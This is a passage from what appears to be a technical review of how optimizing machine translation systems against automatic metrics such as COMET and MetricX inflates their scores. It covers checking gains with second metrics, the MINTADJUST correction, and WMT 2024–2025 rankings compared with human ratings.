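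BLEURT, COMET and BLEU all rose on average, and BLEU fell only for Hindi, by 0.4 points. Training used five of the target languages, but learned metrics also improved for the other 25, including 11 unrelated to the five. Uhlig and colleagues noticed that the system became better at spelling names in Latvian, which was not used in this training. A flaw in how CometKiwi scores one language would not easily explain these improvements, although a weakness common to all languages could. The MQM annotators also found fewer errors after training. This is the strongest support for a gain in any of these training studies, because the annotators marked errors in the translations without relying on a metric.

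Human evaluation is especially important for Cross-Preference Learning, which used COMET both to choose the training pairs and to measure the main results. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the COMET score was about 0.85 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some bias from the metric is unavoidable. They also had GPT-5 score 1,200 sentences from 0 to 100, and the new system scored 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than a fine-tuned one. The human study of 200 cases supported GPT-5's assessment. ALTI+, a separate measure of faithfulness to the source, rose only from 54.67 to 54.90.

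When they chose the pairs with BLEU instead of COMET, the final COMET score was about one point lower, and they concluded that BLEU is a worse guide. BLEU may well be worse, but this comparison is subject to metric interference, because a test scored by COMET favours pairs chosen by COMET. Human raters would have to compare the two systems to settle the question.

Both methods train the system on its own translations, which Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found to give more consistent results. Both also limit how much training can change the system, one by comparing it with the starting model and the other by using a fixed set of training pairs. Both were tested mostly on languages with good data. Any of these features may have helped, but neither study varied them and had people rate the results.

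### Does training inflate more than decoding?

Training has produced by far the worst failures. In the 2024 decoding study, choosing translations with MetricX-QE made them worse but left most of them usable. Training on MetricX alone made more than nine in ten translations useless to anyone who needed the requested language. Decoding can pick a Chinese sentence as the best Icelandic translation, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, only if the system happens to produce one, but training can make the system produce such sentences regularly.

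In ordinary cases, training on metric scores may inflate them less than using the metric to choose outputs. Many of the metric errors that raise a winning translation's score are specific to one sentence, such as a slight preference for one synonym. A system can't apply these unrelated errors to new text, so it learns only what the winning translations have in common, which includes real quality and the metric's systematic biases. The trained system then translates new sentences without the metric choosing the output, so luck in selection no longer raises the score. By this argument, training should reduce inflation from scattered errors and increase inflation from consistent ones.

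Nobody has directly compared training on a metric with using it for decoding. A direct test would apply both methods to the same system with the same metric, match their metric scores, and have the same raters judge both sets of translations. The closest comparison is between two forms of training in the WALAR study. Fine-tuning on the best of 32 candidates raised XCOMET, a learned metric, by 2.3 points and spBLEU, a lexical one, by 1.6. GRPO with the same reward raised them by 6.4 and 2.2. GRPO's gain was therefore nearly three times as large on XCOMET but less than one and a half times as large on spBLEU. A larger share of GRPO's XCOMET gain may have been inflated, or spBLEU may have scored good paraphrases too low.

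Human ratings are missing mainly for cases where learned metrics rise, BLEU falls a little and the text looks normal, as with Yan and colleagues' COMET-trained system and many systems trained with CPO. Raters' judgment matters most in these cases, because obvious failures, such as a hotel review or a Korean translation that should have been Chinese, can be rejected without them. Raters have also compared only the starting system with the finished one. Gao and colleagues tracked quality against KL divergence throughout training, but they used a gold reward model instead of people. There is no such curve for translation based on human ratings.

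Even the studies that used human raters don't show how much of a gain was inflated, because they didn't measure the gain in metric score and the gain in human ratings in the same units. WALAR came close, because MetricX already uses the MQM scale, but the raters only gave preferences instead of scoring translations on that scale.

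## Checking with a different metric

Developers who have no human ratings usually check a gain by scoring the system with a second metric. Tan and colleagues went further, using five other metrics and a small human evaluation. Pombal and colleagues say developers usually do something simpler, either keeping the metric they optimized or switching to a single other one.

### Three premises

A developer who reports that COMET rose and that MetricX rose too is relying on three premises:

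1. The second metric tracks quality.
2. Nobody used it to select or train the system.
3. Its errors are independent of the first metric's errors.

If all three hold, a clear rise in the second metric means that the translations improved.

The first premise can be weak, because a noisy metric is good enough if its errors cancel over a thousand segments. Learned metrics often meet this standard. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET agreed significantly with human raters in both directions between Spanish and Esperanto, although neither was fine-tuned on Esperanto. But *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that metrics are poor at distinguishing translations of the same source, especially when all of them are good, which is the comparison developers of strong systems have to make.

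The first premise is false for some texts. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) compared ways of translating memes in Russian films into English. Three leading learned metrics tended to rank unaided translation among the best methods and translation with an added analysis among the worst, the reverse of the human ranking.

Developers can verify the second premise for their own work, but not always for the model they started from. Its makers may have filtered their training data with the same metric.

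The third premise matters most, and papers seldom state it. Pombal and colleagues doubt that it holds in machine translation, because most metrics are trained on similar data and have similar architectures.

### How much inflation a correlated metric reveals

The selection model S = Q + e can include a second metric, with score

T = Q + f

The developer selects with S and checks with T. Suppose T's error f has the same variance s² as e, and that the two errors have correlation r among candidates for the same source. (Here r no longer means the correlation between score and quality.)

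Selection raises the average of e by the inflated gain, k · s² / √(q² + s²). Because f has the same variance and correlates with e at r, it rises by r times as much. So

rise in T = rise in quality + r × inflated gain = k · (q² + r·s²) / √(q² + s²)

The gap between the two metrics' gains is (1 − r) × the inflated gain, where r is the share of the inflated gain that also appears in the check metric. If the two metrics' errors are independent, the check metric rises by exactly as much as quality, however noisy it is. The check can't detect inflation if the errors are identical, because both metrics then rise by the same amount.

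With q² = s² = 1, k = 2 and r = 0.7, the target metric gains 2.83, the check gains 2.40 and quality gains 1.41. The check reveals only 30% of the inflation. A developer who trusted the check would conclude that 85% of the target metric's gain was real, when the true figure is 50%.

The developer can't work out r from the two gains. These three cases produce the same readings:

| Variance of quality (q²) | Variance of each error (s²) | Error correlation (r) | Target's gain | Check's gain | Quality gain |
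|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.83 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.83 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 2.83 | 2.40 | 0 |

The ratio of the two gains, 0.85, is the correlation between the two metrics' scores among the candidates. It shows how similarly the metrics score, but not whether they agree because both reflect quality or because both make the same mistakes.

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) used MBR decoding with COMET to choose among 256 English-to-German translations. COMET rose by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5. They call this pattern overfitting to COMET, but it is also compatible with a large real improvement, because even a check with fully independent errors would rise less than the target. The translation model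 had only 418 million parameters and plenty of room to improve.

One proposed remedy keeps the strongest patterns in the table of pairwise MBR scores and discards the rest as noise. Its evaluation uses the average score on the metrics that were not used to choose the translations, which again assumes that the metrics' errors are independent. If a metric overrates one translation against every pseudo-reference, the method would probably keep that error, because it is itself a strong pattern.

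### Where shared errors come from

Training data is one source of errors that metrics share. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), direct assessments remain the most abundant data for training neural metrics, even though WMT has moved on to MQM and ESA. Several metrics can therefore learn the same mistakes from the raters. *Penalizing Length* (2025) notes that metrics trained mainly on machine output often underrate human translations, whose wording is more varied.

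Metric developers also compete on the same tests. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that WMT's standard way of ranking metrics gives more weight to adequacy than to fluency. A metric that also favors adequacy ranks higher, so over the years developers keep the metrics that share this bias.

In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) measured how often two evaluators order a pair of systems differently, on nine datasets covering translation, summarization, dialogue and image description. Two automatic metrics disagreed on 20% of pairs on average, while a metric and a human criterion disagreed on 35%.

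These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors two metrics share. If each were wrong on 35% of pairs and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 46% of pairs (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). If they disagree on only 20%, each is wrong alone on 10% and both are wrong on 25%, so about seven in ten of each metric's errors are shared. This estimate is probably too high for a check with a modern metric, because it counts human raters' mistakes as shared errors and many of the metrics were older ones, such as BLEU and several variants of ROUGE.

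Modern metrics do share some serious errors, though. In a German-to-English example from *M²PO* (2025), one system left out *nur* ("only") and *restentleerte* ("completely emptied"), which a faithfulness evaluation classed as a major omission. Another system made only a minor omission. Yet two metrics developed by different companies both gave the first translation the better score. MetricX-24 gave it 4.03 against 5.25 (lower is better), and a large CometKiwi model gave it 69.38 against 45.48 (higher is better).

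*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) found a similar problem across social media posts as a whole. Human scores fell from 2.33 for error-free translations to 0.29 for severely flawed ones, while CometKiwi scores rose by 7%, BERTScore by 9% and XCOMET by 31%. Someone comparing only these three metrics could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. The proposed explanation is that severe errors in these posts usually come from translating slang or cultural references literally, which keeps the translation close to the source. The two groups contain different posts, so some of the difference may come from the posts themselves.

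### Checking data filtered by a metric

Pombal and colleagues first studied a mild form of optimization, in which the metric only chooses the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open language model, on 80,000 translated examples from a pool of 10 million. In one version they drew the examples at random, and in the other three they took those that CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference. Any two of these selections had at most about 3% of their combined examples in common. These are the results for English to Chinese:

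| Data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| XCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Each metric used for selection scored its own system highest, so the table can't show which filter was best. But filtering probably helped, because nearly all the scores, including most of the lexical ones, improved on the random draw.

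The other directions are more informative. In German to English and Chinese to English, the system trained on data selected by CometKiwi came first on all nine metrics that Pombal and colleagues used, so even MetricX scored it above the system trained on MetricX's selection. Metric interference would have favored MetricX's selection in that comparison, so the result is better evidence for CometKiwi's selection than any win on CometKiwi itself. In German to English, the data selected by MetricX even led to a worse MetricX score than random data did, 5.56 against 4.60. The bias from filtering is evidently weak enough for real differences to outweigh it.

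### Checking translations chosen by COMET

The bias was stronger when a metric chose the translations directly. In the Tower experiment described earlier, MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38. The table shows how this change affected scores on eight other metrics. The second column gives each metric's correlation with COMET on different translations of the same source, averaged over the test set.

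| Check | Correlation with COMET | Greedy | MBR with COMET | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.75 | 72.89 | 72.55 | Worse |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.40 | 1.30 | Better |
| chrF | 0.67 | 43.23 | 39.75 | Worse |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 44.46 | 40.21 | Worse |
| XCOMET | 0.62 | 87.27 | 87.95 | Better |
| CometKiwi | 0.56 | 81.23 | 81.95 | Better |
| MetricX, no reference | 0.47 | 1.34 | 1.17 | Better |
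| XCOMET, no reference | 0.41 | 84.31 | 85.58 | Better |

Choosing an independent check by its low correlation with the target would have led the developer here to XCOMET without a reference, which supports the gain, while BLEURT, the most correlated metric, contradicts it. In the other three directions tested, every learned metric improved, including BLEURT, and both lexical metrics fell. Nobody rated these translations, so it isn't known which metrics were right.

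The correlation between two metrics' scores is a poor guide because it mixes shared quality with shared error. If ρ is that correlation and each metric's scores correlate with quality at c, the selection model gives

r = (ρ − c²) / (1 − c²)

The correlation ρ between COMET and BLEURT is about 0.75. Their errors correlate at about 0.51 if each metric correlates with quality at 0.7, and at 0.67 if each correlates with quality at only 0.5. When two inaccurate metrics agree closely, their errors must overlap, and measuring their accuracy requires human ratings.

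Pombal and colleagues then checked how often COMET and chrF agreed on individual segments. As a comparison free of interference, they used greedy translations by the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Tower models. The metrics agreed on which translation was better in more than 70% of segments. When they compared greedy decoding with MBR decoding by COMET, the metrics still agreed in about 63%. In about 33% of segments, COMET rose while chrF fell, and these segments drove the disagreement in the averages.

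COMET's scores were also too high relative to chrF when the translations were chosen using BLEURT, though by less than when they were chosen using COMET. COMET would therefore have been a biased check for a developer who optimized for BLEURT.

Human ratings from WMT 2024 showed a similar distortion. For English to Chinese, Pombal and colleagues compared a Tower system that used MBR decoding with COMET against four weaker systems, then did the same for GPT-4, which did not use COMET. The relationship between differences in COMET scores and differences in human ratings was not the same for Tower as for GPT-4. This is the most direct evidence in the study because it doesn't rely on chrF. But it covers only one translation direction, and Tower and GPT-4 differ in more than their decoding.

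### MINTADJUST

Pombal and colleagues wanted to correct COMET's score without collecting human ratings. Their method, MINTADJUST, estimates what COMET would have given a translation if COMET had not helped to choose it:

1. Take a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower with greedy decoding, and translate the test set.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics. The main version uses chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
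3. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the others. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees, and fitted one for each language pair.
4. Score the optimized system with the other metrics, feed those scores to the model, and use its prediction in place of the actual COMET score.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86, MINTADJUST reports about 86.

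They tested this on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, comparing the Tower system that used COMET with its competitors. The measure was soft pairwise accuracy, which takes a p-value for "system A is better than system B" from the human ratings and another from the metric. The accuracy on that pair of systems is

1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

A metric therefore loses points when it assigns high certainty to a judgment that the raters are unsure about. The "high-quality" column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

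| Evaluator | All pairs | High-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, used to choose Tower's output | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST improves on plain COMET by a negligible 0.0001 across all pairs, because gains for Japanese and Hindi and a loss for Ukrainian almost cancel out. On the high-quality pairs the improvement is 0.0071, but there are only 32 of them, so this amounts to about a quarter of one comparison. Most of it comes from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still very low.

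The table also shows that switching to another single metric did not help. CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX were all slightly less accurate than COMET, even though the translations being tested were chosen using COMET.

MINTADJUST can't remove errors that its input metrics share with COMET, and Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that those inputs are biased too. In the selection model with r = 0.7, suppose the developer fits a straight line that predicts the target's score from the check's. Its slope is 0.85, so a rise of 2.40 on the check becomes a corrected gain of 2.04, which is closer to the real gain of 1.41 than the original 2.83 but still too high. With independent errors, the same procedure would give 0.71, which is too low.

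The choice of input metrics mattered more than the correction. With reference-based metrics only, accuracy on all pairs rose to 0.8512, and to 0.8656 when the model learned from all the other systems' translations. The second figure is the best of 18 configurations on the same test data, so some of that improvement is probably luck. With lexical metrics only, accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.65. Pombal and colleagues also tried an ensemble that learns to predict human ratings from metric scores. It reached 0.8080, so using human ratings of earlier systems did not solve the problem either.

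### Lexical metrics as checks

BLEU and chrF are arguably the most independent metrics because they don't learn from human ratings or use a pretrained model, so they can't share errors that come from either. That is why they revealed the Chinese sentences among Tan and colleagues' Icelandic translations when the learned metrics did not.

Overlap metrics such as chrF penalize legitimate rewording, and MBR decoding with a learned metric often changes the wording. If COMET slightly overrates smooth paraphrases while chrF underrates all paraphrases, their errors are negatively correlated. Suppose chrF's errors have twice the standard deviation of COMET's and correlate with them at −0.7. With q² = s² = 1 and k = 2, quality rises by 1.41 but the chrF score falls by 0.57, so the check wrongly indicates a loss.

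The WMT comparisons suggest that something like this happens in practice. These are the accuracies on the high-quality pairs for four of the 11 directions:

| Direction | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English to Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| English to Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.218 | 0.788 |

Each row adds up to about 1, as do four others. The formula gives this sum when one metric rates Tower better with certainty and the other rates it worse with certainty. COMET was right where raters preferred Tower, and chrF was right where they preferred its rivals. A developer could have predicted both verdicts without reading a translation, so neither is much evidence of whether Tower was better in a particular language. In eight of the 11 directions, the accuracy of CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX equalled COMET's to four decimal places,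 so they almost certainly gave the same verdict and would not have resolved the disagreement.

Lexical metrics also track quality better in some languages than in others. In the Esperanto comparison, chrF++ agreed with raters less than COMET and MetricX did, and BLEU was close to random for translation into Esperanto. In the ratings that Kovacs and colleagues collected, chrF's rank correlation with MQM was 0.04 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.25 for MetricX. For English to Hausa, chrF's correlation was 0.08, slightly higher than those of MetricX and COMET22.

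*Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found a clearer advantage for a lexical metric in Fongbe, a West African language. BLEU scores ranged from 0.53 to 7.18 and separated the systems well, while BERTScore, a learned metric, stayed between 0.83 and 0.88 despite large differences in quality. A learned metric can't measure quality in a language that barely appears in its model's pretraining data, so a lexical metric may be the better check for such languages.

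### Errors that current metrics miss

Lexical metrics also depend entirely on the human reference, so they can penalize a correct translation when the reference contains an error. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the best machine system outranked the reference in all three of WMT's 2024 MQM evaluations. Across the evaluations from 2022 to 2024, raters marked errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair.

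To test this, Kim and colleagues kept a translation fixed and damaged its reference. A good metric should give a higher score with the clean reference than with the damaged one. They used 705 English segments with references in German, Chinese and Korean and seven kinds of damage. Most were easy to detect, but two were not. The table gives the share of segments where the damaged reference produced the higher score:

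| Metric | Names swapped | Reference in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 0% |
| UniTE | 65% | 4% |
| XCOMET-XXL | 27% | 12% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 14% |

The learned metrics handled swapped names better than chrF did but handled the wrong language worse, so a developer who used chrF with a learned metric would catch more errors than one who used two metrics of the same kind. When only a few names in the reference were wrong, the failure rate rose to 38% for XCOMET and 30% for MetricX.

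The chrF figure for names is suspicious. Replacing a name in the reference with one that the translation doesn't contain should reduce the overlap, but chrF rose by 43 points on average. Such a large rise suggests that the references, which GPT-5.5 wrote, resembled the translations in other ways, and this could also have raised the learned metrics' failure rates.

WMT's 2024 English-to-German data offers a more natural test, because it has two human references. Kim and colleagues treated one as the translation and kept only the 288 segments where raters had found no errors in it. chrF's correlation with the human scores was 0.14 when the other reference was also free of errors and −0.16 when it contained errors. XCOMET's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but the correlation for CometKiwi, which doesn't use a reference, fell by the same amount, so the segments probably explain that drop.

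Kim and colleagues also tried to detect bad references by comparing XCOMET's score with that of its reference-free counterpart. A large gap was a good sign that the reference contained copied source text or belonged to another sentence, but the gap was no better than guessing at detecting swapped names. Averaging the two scores could not help, because the reference-free score is the same for both references. Taking the lower score reduced XCOMET's failures from 38% to 21%, but only by ignoring the reference in more than half of the segments.

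REBEAL damages references instead of translations, so it doesn't directly measure how often metrics miss a wrong name in a system's output. But Amrhein and Sennrich had already found that MBR decoding with COMET produces wrong names. If the second metric is also insensitive to names, it will not reveal these errors.

### What agreement and disagreement between metrics justify

When both metrics improve, the check's gain can set an upper limit on the real gain. In the selection model, quality rises by no more than the check does, provided that the two metrics' errors are not negatively correlated and both scores are on the same human scale. If the target then gains 2.83 and the check 2.40, a developer can say that quality rose by at most 2.40. The check sets no lower limit, as the case with no quality gain shows. Few developers put their scores on a common human scale.

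A fall in a second learned metric is more informative. In this model, selection alone can't lower the second metric's average score if the two metrics' errors are positively correlated. A clear fall therefore means that the errors are negatively correlated or that the target metric has started to give bad translations high scores. BLEURT's fall under COMET-QE reranking in 2021 was an example of the second, which human raters confirmed. In either case, the developer should not report the target metric's gain as an improvement until people have rated the output.

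When only lexical metrics fall, the segments where COMET rises and chrF falls are a natural place to start reading. A reader who looks only at those segments will miss any error the two metrics share, because the metrics agree on the segments where it occurs.

A developer who has human ratings of the optimized output could estimate r, the correlation between the two metrics' errors, by computing each metric's error on every segment. Those ratings would already show whether that system had improved. The estimate would be useful for checking later versions, but only if further optimization does not change how the errors are related.

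## Pooled metric rankings against human rankings at the WMT competitions

A developer who doubts a single metric can average several. The yearly WMT competition shows how well this works, because its organizers rank the same translations first with a combination of metrics and then with human annotators. Many entrants also use metrics to build their systems.

In 2024, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the likely reason is that Tower-v2 chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET, and the automatic ranking also used COMET. MINTADJUST was later applied to this entry's scores to try to correct them. For the next competition, WMT (2025) announced a panel of LLM judges "to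 minimize the metric bias", but the organizers' final procedure, AUTORANK, combined two LLM judges with three trained metrics.

### AUTORANK's five evaluators

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe three families of evaluators:

| Family | Evaluators | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | GPT-4.1 and Command A, both with a prompt called GEMBA-ESA | No |
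| Trained metrics | MetricX-24 and XCOMET | Yes |
| Quality estimation | CometKiwi | No |

The evaluator families were expected to fail in different ways. For example, a poor reference can't distort the scores of evaluators that don't use one. The GEMBA-ESA prompt names the target language, which should help the judges reject fluent text in the wrong language.

To combine the scores, AUTORANK first averages each metric over the test set, which gives every system a score x. It then rescales that metric:

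z = (x − median) / (best score − 25th percentile)

The median, best score and percentile are taken over all systems in the language pair. AUTORANK averages z over the five evaluators with equal weights and rescales the result so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems. Among 40 systems, a value of 4.0 means that a system is 8% of the way from the best to the worst, not necessarily that it is in fourth place.

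Using the 25th percentile instead of the lowest score keeps one broken entry from shrinking the differences among the others, but an inflated top score still affects the scaling. Suppose a metric's median is 80, its 25th percentile is 70 and its best score is 90. The best system gets a scaled score of 0.50, and a system with a raw score of 84 gets 0.20. If training then raises the best raw score to 100 with no change in quality, the scaled scores become 0.67 and 0.13, so the lead grows from 0.30 to 0.53. The differences among the remaining systems also shrink by a third, so this metric has less influence on their order.

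For Bhojpuri and Maasai, two languages on which nobody has established that the trained metrics work, AUTORANK used only chrF++.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT's human ranks

AUTORANK put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Tencent's Hunyuan, first in 15 of the 16 translation directions that people rated. The annotators' rankings of it are listed below. A range such as 2–4 means that the ratings don't reliably separate a system from its neighbours, and human translations are included as entries in the ranking. Scores are on the ESA scale except in the two marked directions, where they are MQM penalties with a minus sign.

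| Direction | Human rank | Human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese to Chinese (MQM) | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
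| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

Kocmi and colleagues call the system's performance considerably lower than that of the top systems. That is fair for Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, but not for Chinese, where it trailed the winner by 0.2 points. In the 15 directions where it ranked first on automatic metrics, its median human ranking among the machine systems was fourth, a strong result for a model this small. It was also the best constrained system (one with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters) in 10 directions. The human ratings are therefore more consistent with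 a good system that had an exaggerated metric score than with overoptimization. However, nobody rated the same model without its metric-based training, so the ratings can't show how much of its quality came from that training.

The last few rows need separate explanations. Many systems asked for Egyptian Arabic wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and annotators scored that output almost zero. In Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on chrF++ alone, so inflated scores from learned metrics can't explain its ranking, and even the human translation scored only 9.6. Bhojpuri is the only direction where AUTORANK did not rank Shy-hunyuan-MT first.

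### Why five evaluators shared one bias

Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the system's training signal. They describe the training as GRPO with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt run on DeepSeek V3, although their table of entries lists contrastive preference training instead of reinforcement learning. If the description is right, three of AUTORANK's five evaluators were closely related to a reward. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and both LLM judges used a GEMBA prompt. The organizers had included GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank with trained metrics, but they note that some teams had used it as a reward.

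CometKiwi belongs to the same line of models as XCOMET. The remaining metric, MetricX, has a fifth of the weight and, like the COMET models, learned from WMT's human ratings. If training inflates the other four rescaled scores by 0.5 and leaves MetricX's unchanged, the average is still inflated by 0.4.

The five evaluators often disagreed about individual paragraphs. When Kocmi and colleagues sorted the systems' scores for each paragraph into ten equal groups, the evaluators placed the same translation at least six groups apart in 24% of cases. But averaging their scores doesn't remove a preference that most of them share.

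Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used the 2025 human ratings to test pooling directly. They scored 25,824 translations by 37 systems in seven directions with three metrics, none of which saw a reference, and compared the resulting system rankings with the human ones. In the correlation they used, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Evaluator | Agreement with human ranking |
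|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.29 |
| CometKiwi | 0.17 |
| XCOMET | 0.12 |
| All three, weighted | 0.26 |

The pool did slightly worse than its best metric. All four correlations are probably too low, because AUTORANK helped choose which systems people rated. Most of those systems had high metric scores, and a correlation shrinks when one variable covers a narrow range.

### Metrics that decide who gets a human rating

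WMT had 36 participating teams, and the organizers collected 24 further systems. This was too many for people to rate, so the organizers aimed for human evaluation of 18 systems per translation direction. They first chose the eight constrained systems with the best AUTORANK values, then filled the remaining places with the best of the other systems. A system that was not chosen kept its automatic rank as its official result.

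A system with inflated scores can therefore take a better system's place in the human evaluation, and nobody could tell from the human ratings, because the better system would have none. The cut went badly wrong for Egyptian Arabic, although the cause there was dialect. Nine of the 18 machine systems that people rated scored below 4 out of 100, including four with AUTORANK values between 1.0 and 3.5. IRB-MT, with a worse value of 11.1, scored 51.9 and came seventh. Another 19 systems got no human rating, and some of them may have written better Egyptian Arabic than the nine.

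Anyone who uses a metric to shortlist systems for human evaluation runs the same risk.

### Could the test itself explain the gap?

Metric and human rankings can differ for reasons other than optimization. At WMT 2025, annotators read whole documents, and for some texts they also saw a video or a screenshot, while the metrics scored one paragraph at a time. The organizers had also deliberately picked hard source texts. On a set of texts that all the annotators rated, their scores correlated with each other at only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese.

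These problems affect every entry, so if they were the whole explanation, systems built with metrics should not lose more places than other systems in the human ranking. The table below gives a rough test of this, using the published results for the 13 directions that remain without Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Maasai. Among the machine systems that people rated, it shows how many places each gained or lost on average when ranked by human score instead of AUTORANK. The second column shows what the organizers list for each team.

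| System | Use of metrics | Directions | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | None listed | 13 | +4.1 |
| Algharb | MBR and QE | 10 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None listed | 11 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None listed | 13 | +0.8 |
| Wenyiil | MBR and QE | 10 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | None listed | 13 | +0.3 |
| UvA-MT | None listed | 12 | −2.3 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR | 13 | −2.4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rewards | 13 | −2.5 |
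| Laniqo | MBR and QE | 11 | −3.5 |
| Yolu | MBR | 10 | −3.7 |

Annotator noise can't easily produce this pattern. Claude 4 gained places in 11 directions and lost none, while Yolu lost places in all ten of its directions. Random errors would have moved both systems up in some directions and down in others. Shy-hunyuan-MT's figure is weaker evidence than Yolu's, because a system that starts in first place can't rise. Part of Claude 4's rise also comes from other systems falling, since rankings are relative.

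Three systems don't fit this pattern. Algharb and Wenyiil each used both MBR decoding and QE but still moved up, and annotators put Algharb first in English to Chinese. UvA-MT moved down with no metric listed. Its biggest loss, seven places, was in Serbian, where it wrote 96% of its words in Latin letters although the task required Cyrillic. Some annotators marked down whole segments for that alone. Without Serbian, its average loss is 1.9 places, which remains unexplained.

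Missing context doesn't explain the differences among the general-purpose models either. If metrics undervalued consistency across a document, the models that translated whole documents at once should have gained most. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material this way and gained almost nothing, while Claude 4 (68%) and DeepSeek-V3 (57%) both gained more. Three models are too few to be conclusive.

A better-controlled comparison comes from one model entered in two forms. The organizers ran Command A, a general-purpose language model, without further training. CommandA-WMT started from the same model and added preference training and MBR decoding. In six of the 13 directions, people rated both on the same texts (a lower AUTORANK value is better):

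| Direction | AUTORANK, Command A | AUTORANK, CommandA-WMT | Human, Command A | Human, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean (MQM) | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |

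AUTORANK improved in all six cases and human scores in five, so the gain was mostly real, but AUTORANK seems to have exaggerated it. In two directions GPT-4.1 had the same AUTORANK value as CommandA-WMT, yet annotators scored GPT-4.1 higher in both, with 92.1 against 88.7 for Czech to Ukrainian and −3.3 against −4.3 for Korean. GPT-4.1 and Command A were AUTORANK's two judges, so either may have favoured its own translations.

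Kaze-MT and In2x dropped further, but in fewer translation directions. Kaze-MT used an existing 72-billion-parameter model without further training and applied QE to an ensemble's output. Among the rated machine systems for Japanese to Chinese, AUTORANK placed it fourth and the annotators placed it ninth. In2x, which used MBR decoding, fell from second to a tie for tenth in the same direction, and from second to twelfth for English to Japanese.

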